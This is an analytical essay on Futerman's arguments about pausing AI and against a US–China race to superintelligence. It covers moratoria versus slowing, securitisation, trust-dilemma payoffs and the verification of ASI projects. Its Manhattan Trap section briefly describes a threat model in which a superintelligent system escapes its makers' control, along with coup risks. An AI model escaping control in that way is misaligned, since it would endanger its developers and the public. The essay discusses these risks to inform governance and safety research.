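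- A pause would probably not cover chips. If their price-performance kept doubling every two and a half years, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that improvement at once, and capabilities might jump too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes.
- Research would move underground or to countries with looser rules. Relations between countries inside and outside the pause would turn hostile, perhaps to the point of war.

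The first problem depends on timing, since a pause imposed later would leave researchers with more advanced systems to study. The second is harder to avoid. Governments would have to restrict chips as well or lift the pause very gradually, and Belrose doubted they would manage either.

In a comment that appears to answer Belrose, Futerman objected that these predictions describe different scenarios. Governments that don't restrict chips and let companies move abroad must regard AI as an important but fairly ordinary issue, like climate change. If they are ready to fight over a breach of the pause, they must regard it as a matter of survival. One country is unlikely to do both. If the United States or China felt that strongly, it would try economic and diplomatic pressure first, and most smaller countries would give in.

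He accepted that each outcome was plausible by itself and argued only for less confidence in the list as a whole. The objection is sound against the full list, but Belrose's case does not depend on every outcome in it. A jump in capabilities when the pause ends would be dangerous even if no country threatened another.

Futerman has also defended a pause by a single major power, such as the United States, China, Britain or the European Union. He thinks such a pause, with the right message, could push others towards a global one, whether or not they coordinated. He could imagine an American pause in particular starting a chain reaction. Belrose instead expected other governments to seize the chance to get ahead.

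Which of them is right depends on how those governments interpret the decision. Giving up a valuable lead is some evidence that the leading country sincerely fears the technology, and is more convincing than a speech. A rival might still conclude that the leader had lost its nerve. Futerman offered the chain reaction as a possibility and gave no example of one.

### A moratorium or a slowdown

Futerman thought much of this debate was confused about the word "pause". In a short post published on 4 August 2024, "Deconfusing Pauses", he distinguished a long-term moratorium from measures that only slow AI down.

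| | Long-term moratorium | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent superintelligence for the long term | Buy time to solve alignment or improve governance |
| Who must act | The great powers, by international agreement | Leading states or companies, alone if necessary |
| Enforcement | Strict, possibly with a threat of force | No threat of force needed |
| What must motivate governments | A belief that AGI itself threatens survival | Any of several concerns, such as biosecurity or fairness |
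| Closest precedents | Proposals for international control of nuclear weapons | Limits on nuclear energy, human cloning and bioweapons |
| Checking compliance | May need new technology, including advanced but narrow AI | Existing technology is enough |

A moratorium in this sense is a complete plan for staying safe. It could start weak, since at first it would only have to stop AGI built by today's methods. Eventually it would have to bind private companies as well as states and survive large changes in technology. Futerman admitted that nothing on this scale had ever happened, but he did not think it was obviously more ambitious than the other plans.

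Futerman argued that slowing AI development is useful under almost any plan. Governments could limit computing power, tighten safety rules or make developers liable for harm, and each measure would help even if the others failed. He thought such measures might delay AGI by years or decades, but would not lead to a moratorium by themselves. He wanted people to drop the word "pause" because it is used for both, which makes slowing seem as hard as agreeing on a global treaty and a lasting moratorium seem as easy as extending a few regulations.

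One reader replied that an indefinite moratorium would itself be a catastrophe, because either science in general would have to stop, or it would continue and make AGI ever easier to build, so that only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent it. Futerman answered that a moratorium can last as long as the technical and social means of upholding it improve faster than progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). This would require drastically slowing one part of science, but he doubted that the slowdown had to spread as widely as the reader feared. He was unsure how long a moratorium could or should last. If it was feasible, he thought "timescales well beyond decades would be very desirable", and that a slower future could still flourish.

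Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, had explained during the forum debate why that condition would be hard to meet. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, so even if an international ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. By one estimate for computer vision, which Barnett called very uncertain, this requirement halves about every nine months, which would mean a roughly 10,000-fold drop in ten years. Small teams can find such improvements, so the authorities would need to watch far more than a few large data centres.

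Barnett concluded that maintaining an AI ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Countries cannot even agree to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban would stand to gain far more than a tax haven does. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but did not think the evidence showed that.

He also took a different lesson from the history of nuclear power. Germany suspended some of its nuclear programme for three months in 2011, which became part of a permanent exit. American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, although building plants there is legal. Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. So regulation can sometimes become something like a ban without a treaty, which makes the line between slowing and a moratorium less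 firm than Futerman suggested. But those examples are national and do not show how to stop every country at once.

Futerman is right to require that enforcement outpace progress, but he gave no reason to expect that it would. The strongest point in his favor is that a moratorium would also slow the research that makes AGI cheaper. Barnett's trends describe a world in which many people are free to work on better chips and algorithms. A ban that removed the funding and careers from that work might slow those trends considerably, though nobody knows by how much.

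### Later coalitions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Futerman had called for a movement that reached across the political spectrum, as this one did, but there is no evidence that his essay contributed to it. Signing a statement is easier than agreeing on a law, because people can demand a stop without agreeing on what should happen next.

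Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a narrower measure, a bill for a moratorium on building data centres in the United States. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, objected that it would crash the AI market and called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". Although the bill is called a moratorium, it is closer to what Futerman means by slowing, since one country would adopt a single measure without waiting for a treaty.

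## The case against a race to superintelligence

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long forecast of the next decade of AI. He expected artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give its owner a military advantage that would hold even against nuclear weapons. He concluded that the United States had to build it before China, in a national effort he called "the Project". Futerman replied on 15 July with *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), arguing that a race was much less inevitable than Aschenbrenner claimed and that predicting one so forcefully could help start it.

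### National security and the security of humanity

Futerman's argument rests on securitisation theory, which comes from the study of international relations. The theory holds that an issue becomes securitised when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Several participants in the Cambridge workshop had feared that this would happen to SRM.

He illustrates this with a country that builds a coal power plant near its border, where the pollution kills ten of its neighbour's citizens a year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but it might bomb the launch site if the country fired a missile that killed five people. The missile does less harm but is the one treated as a security threat, so Futerman concludes that people construct matters of security and do not identify them by the amount of harm alone. The example does not fully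 support this conclusion, because a missile also shows hostile intent and suggests that more may follow.

In most cases the thing to be protected is a nation, but in humanity macrosecuritisation it is all of humanity, and the remedies tend to be mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty instead of military strength. Futerman took this distinction from Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto examined ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. By Futerman's account, Sears found that the serious failures happened when the great powers put national survival ahead of the common threat. This was part of the reason for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons at least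 partly succeeded.

It is hard to separate the effect of how people described a threat from the effect of what states stood to gain using ten cases, several of them about nuclear weapons. Few governments saw any military advantage in ozone-destroying chemicals, for example. Biological weapons are better evidence for Sears, because armies did have a use for them.

Futerman counted words to show which side Aschenbrenner was on. "National security" appears 31 times in "Situational Awareness" and "humanity" six times. Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China. The counts are a fair guide to Aschenbrenner's emphasis, but they aren't evidence that this emphasis would change what a government does. Futerman based that claim on the record of expert communities, which had helped to get action on the ozone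 hole but had failed to get international control of atomic energy.

Aschenbrenner wanted a large American lead partly so that the country could use some of it for safety work at the critical moment. Futerman doubted that it would, because a security establishment that believes it is in a race may not notice that it has won. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

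He also used Aschenbrenner's cost estimates to argue against him. If only an enormous state programme could build such a system, few countries could do it, and they would pay for it only if they thought their survival was at stake. Under the moratorium Futerman favours, countries that didn't believe this would be giving up something expensive and dangerous that they might never have wanted.

### Stephen Clare's objection

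Stephen Clare replied on the forum that Futerman had presented a choice between narratives and left out incentives. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and called it "fanciful". He argued that once both governments understood what ASI could do, each would fear that the other might break out of the agreement, and a few months' lead might be permanent.

Futerman conceded that he had missed this passage, but he still thought that Aschenbrenner had dismissed treaties too quickly. He argued that states that care mainly about their own survival might find a stable agreement, and that persuading them it was impossible might prevent one. But he admitted that his essay would not convince someone who was confident that cooperation is very difficult, that alignment is fairly easy and that an American lead is the best route to a good future.

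Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation. But he said someone still had to show that securitisation was more dangerous overall than pursuing an agreement that might not hold, which has its own risks, such as the spread of the technology.

Narratives and incentives are hard to separate here because governments act on what they believe their incentives to be. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) thought it far from clear that the United States and China were racing to superintelligence. China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it were in a race, and the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They warned that China might feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race took hold. This supports Futerman's fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy, though it is a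 warning and not yet an observed case.

### The Manhattan Trap

Futerman addressed incentives more fully in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper written with Corin Katzke of the research organisation Convergence Analysis. It is dated December 2024 and appeared online as a preprint the following month. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the case for racing and argue that those premises make a race self-defeating.

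Katzke and Futerman identify two premises. The first is that ASI would give the state that builds it first a decisive military advantage, so that rivals, including nuclear powers, could no longer deter that state. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. The second is that states are rational, understand what ASI could do and care above all about their own survival, a view known as defensive realism. They do not argue that either premise is true.

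The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project was about to cancel out its nuclear deterrent, it might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or a limited strike, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk, and none of them helps the case for racing:

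- China might not understand what ASI means, but then the United States has no rival to race against.
- The United States might hide the project, but the energy, construction and staff it needs would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

An American project helps China catch up if China can steal the research, and gives China more reason to attack if it can't.

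The second danger is that the winner loses control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it would be worse and more likely if the military premise is true. A system able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability that such power requires would leave little time to develop or test ways of controlling the system. Competition would also move money and people away from safety work.

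Even a state that avoided both dangers would face a third, because whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country. A small group with an unbeatable weapon, developed quickly and in secret, could ignore Congress and the courts or carry out a coup. Racing could therefore endanger the liberal democracy that its advocates want to protect from Chinese authoritarianism.

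Rendall and colleagues cite the paper on all three dangers but give reasons to doubt the first. Policymakers may dismiss ASI as science fiction until it exists. An attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They still think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

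The sudden leap also poses a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument. It makes losing control more likely, but it may make a preventive war less likely, because a rival with less warning would find it harder to know when to strike.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner would dominate its rivals. A very advanced system might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI but not one whose systems were slightly behind, and theft or sabotage could stop the leader from getting far enough ahead. If they are right, countries lose their main reason to race, but a rival also has less reason to start a war over who wins.

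### The game and its numbers

Many advocates of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers make it a trust dilemma instead, also called a stag hunt. A state would race only if it expected its rival to race. Otherwise it would rather hold back, because building ASI alone would still expose it to war, loss of control and upheaval at home.

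They give these illustrative payoffs for each state:

| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| The state cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| The state defects | 2 | 1 |

The payoff table in the paper matches this game only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff. By the usual convention, it is the row player's. A state that cooperates alone would then get 2 and a state that defects alone would get 0, so cooperation would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. The text clearly describes a trust dilemma, so the numbers are probably in the wrong order.

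If a state thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 10*p* on average and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Cooperation is better when 10*p* exceeds 1 + *p*, so *p* must be greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this threshold, but it illustrates their claim that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

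Other payoffs produce very different thresholds. If mutual cooperation is worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold rises to one half. If it stays at 10 but cooperating alone is worth −20 instead of 0, the threshold is 21/29, or about 72%. The second change is hard for Katzke and Futerman to dismiss, because they assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome. They say that the threshold falls as mutual cooperation becomes more attractive relative to a mutual race, but this holds only if the penalty for cooperating alone does not grow as well. They could answer that a mutual race would be almost as bad as cooperating alone, which would lower the threshold again.

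Their other example shows when a state would still race. The United States is about to build ASI and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination, outcomes the United States considers equally bad. Building therefore seems less risky than waiting, so it builds.

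These figures are illustrative too, and several things could reverse the choice. Verification might lower the 20% to below 10%. The chance of war or a coup might add more than ten percentage points to the risk of building. The United States might also decide that extinction is worse than domination. If China faced the same 10% risk of losing control, waiting would mean a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of domination. The United States would then prefer to wait if it thought extinction was more than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

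### Later models

In most of the later models, a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, is one possible form of the race, and the aim is to find what produces it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, assumes that each side gets nothing if nobody builds ASI, and that a side building alone either wins or loses control. Racing alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning safely, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the chance of losing control, multiplied by how bad that would be. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 10%. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, but that does affect how much trust each side needs before it will hold back.

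*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits Katzke and Futerman with helping to shift the debate from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma. In the paper's model, the trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations. In the others, both states pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. The model assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

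Their formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest. When there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that doubts it can win has less reason to gamble.

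A clear lead also makes agreement harder. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, the laggard will not join a pause until catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, while the leader's threshold is much lower. This is a problem for any plan that relies on one country setting an example, and Katzke and Futerman's symmetrical game cannot represent it. The "pause" in this model is also milder than the cooperation in theirs, because someone still eventually builds ASI, but safely.

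Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Katzke and Futerman's paper as a related criticism of racing, but use their own payoffs. They assign 3 to mutual restraint, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a state with any doubt that its rival would hold back would still do better to race. Their argument therefore depends heavily on their further claim that deterrence and cooperation can keep the rival from racing.

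Two reports from the research organisation RAND suggest that whether states race or cooperate depends on how they weigh the advantage of being first against the risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, list Katzke and Futerman's paper among earlier work on when cooperation is desirable and stable. They find that countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

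Nobody has measured how governments value these outcomes. Roussel and colleagues argue that losing control is now seen as a worse outcome than before, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but none required a government to give up a weapon it thinks its rival may build.

### Checking that nobody is building it

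Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to develop ASI, backed by verification. Arms control often fails because inspections reveal too little to build trust or so much that they endanger the country being inspected. Katzke and Futerman argue that this problem is smallest when a technology is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not yet part of the economy or the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think an ASI project would meet both.

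Building superintelligence would need enormous data centres that a rival could observe from outside. States could add independent auditors, protection for whistleblowers and controls built into the chips. They could also keep the computers that train the largest models separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

The boundary between useful AI and ASI may be much less clear than this. A model that writes software or does research is commercially valuable, and it also helps build the next model. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. If ASI arrives through many such improvements, there may be no separate project to inspect, and an agreement would have to restrict products that companies and armies already use. Companies would resist that even if their governments wanted to cooperate.

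Projects may also become easier to hide. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that they would be harder to control if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms meant training needed far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to eventually make ASI possible on widely available hardware. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if restrictions fail, since whoever built ASI first would then know more about how to control it.

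Hidden projects would also weaken the argument about war, because a rival cannot bomb a programme it does not know about, though it might attack on suspicion. Katzke and Futerman's warning about war and their proposed moratorium both depend on ASI development being visible, and it may not stay visible for as long as a moratorium would have to last.

They say little about enforcement. They argue that if states know a race is disastrous, none has much reason to cheat, and the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce a moratorium. In a post on pauses four months earlier, Futerman had called for strict enforcement. That view is more convincing, because a trust dilemma describes two informed and rational governments, while a moratorium would also have to withstand mistaken leaders, changes of government and private companies with different aims.

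### The argument for Washington

On 9 April 2025, Futerman and Katzke made their case to a policy audience in the AI Frontiers article *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. They began with the atomic bomb, which gave the United States unmatched influence but then led to an arms race that brought the country close to destruction. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy estimated the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

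In the December paper, they had written that the idea of racing to ASI had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy. They now thought the country seemed to be moving towards such a race. They pointed to new export controls on chips and models, an order by President Biden to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, and President Trump's support for Stargate, a private data-centre venture. Stargate's investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, while the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. These are signs of a general contest over AI, which the two authors had distinguished from a race to ASI.

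The article is more specific than the paper about what to do first. Futerman and Katzke proposed that American and Chinese officials and technical experts hold talks to agree on the dangers and work out how to verify restraint. The talks could lead to a wider agreement and perhaps an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. They suggested that Trump's unusual foreign policy style might suit the task, and urged him to bring China into negotiations by opposing any attempt to build ASI, at home or abroad.

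The article left out the example in which a rational state still races, which shows the limits of the trust dilemma. It also argued mainly from American national security, which Futerman had criticised Aschenbrenner for doing nine months earlier. This was a sensible way to reach people who already thought in those terms, and the article used it to argue for restraint. But if Sears is right, national security is a risky basis for an agreement, because an official who accepts that ASI is a matter of national survival may still decide that building it first is safest.
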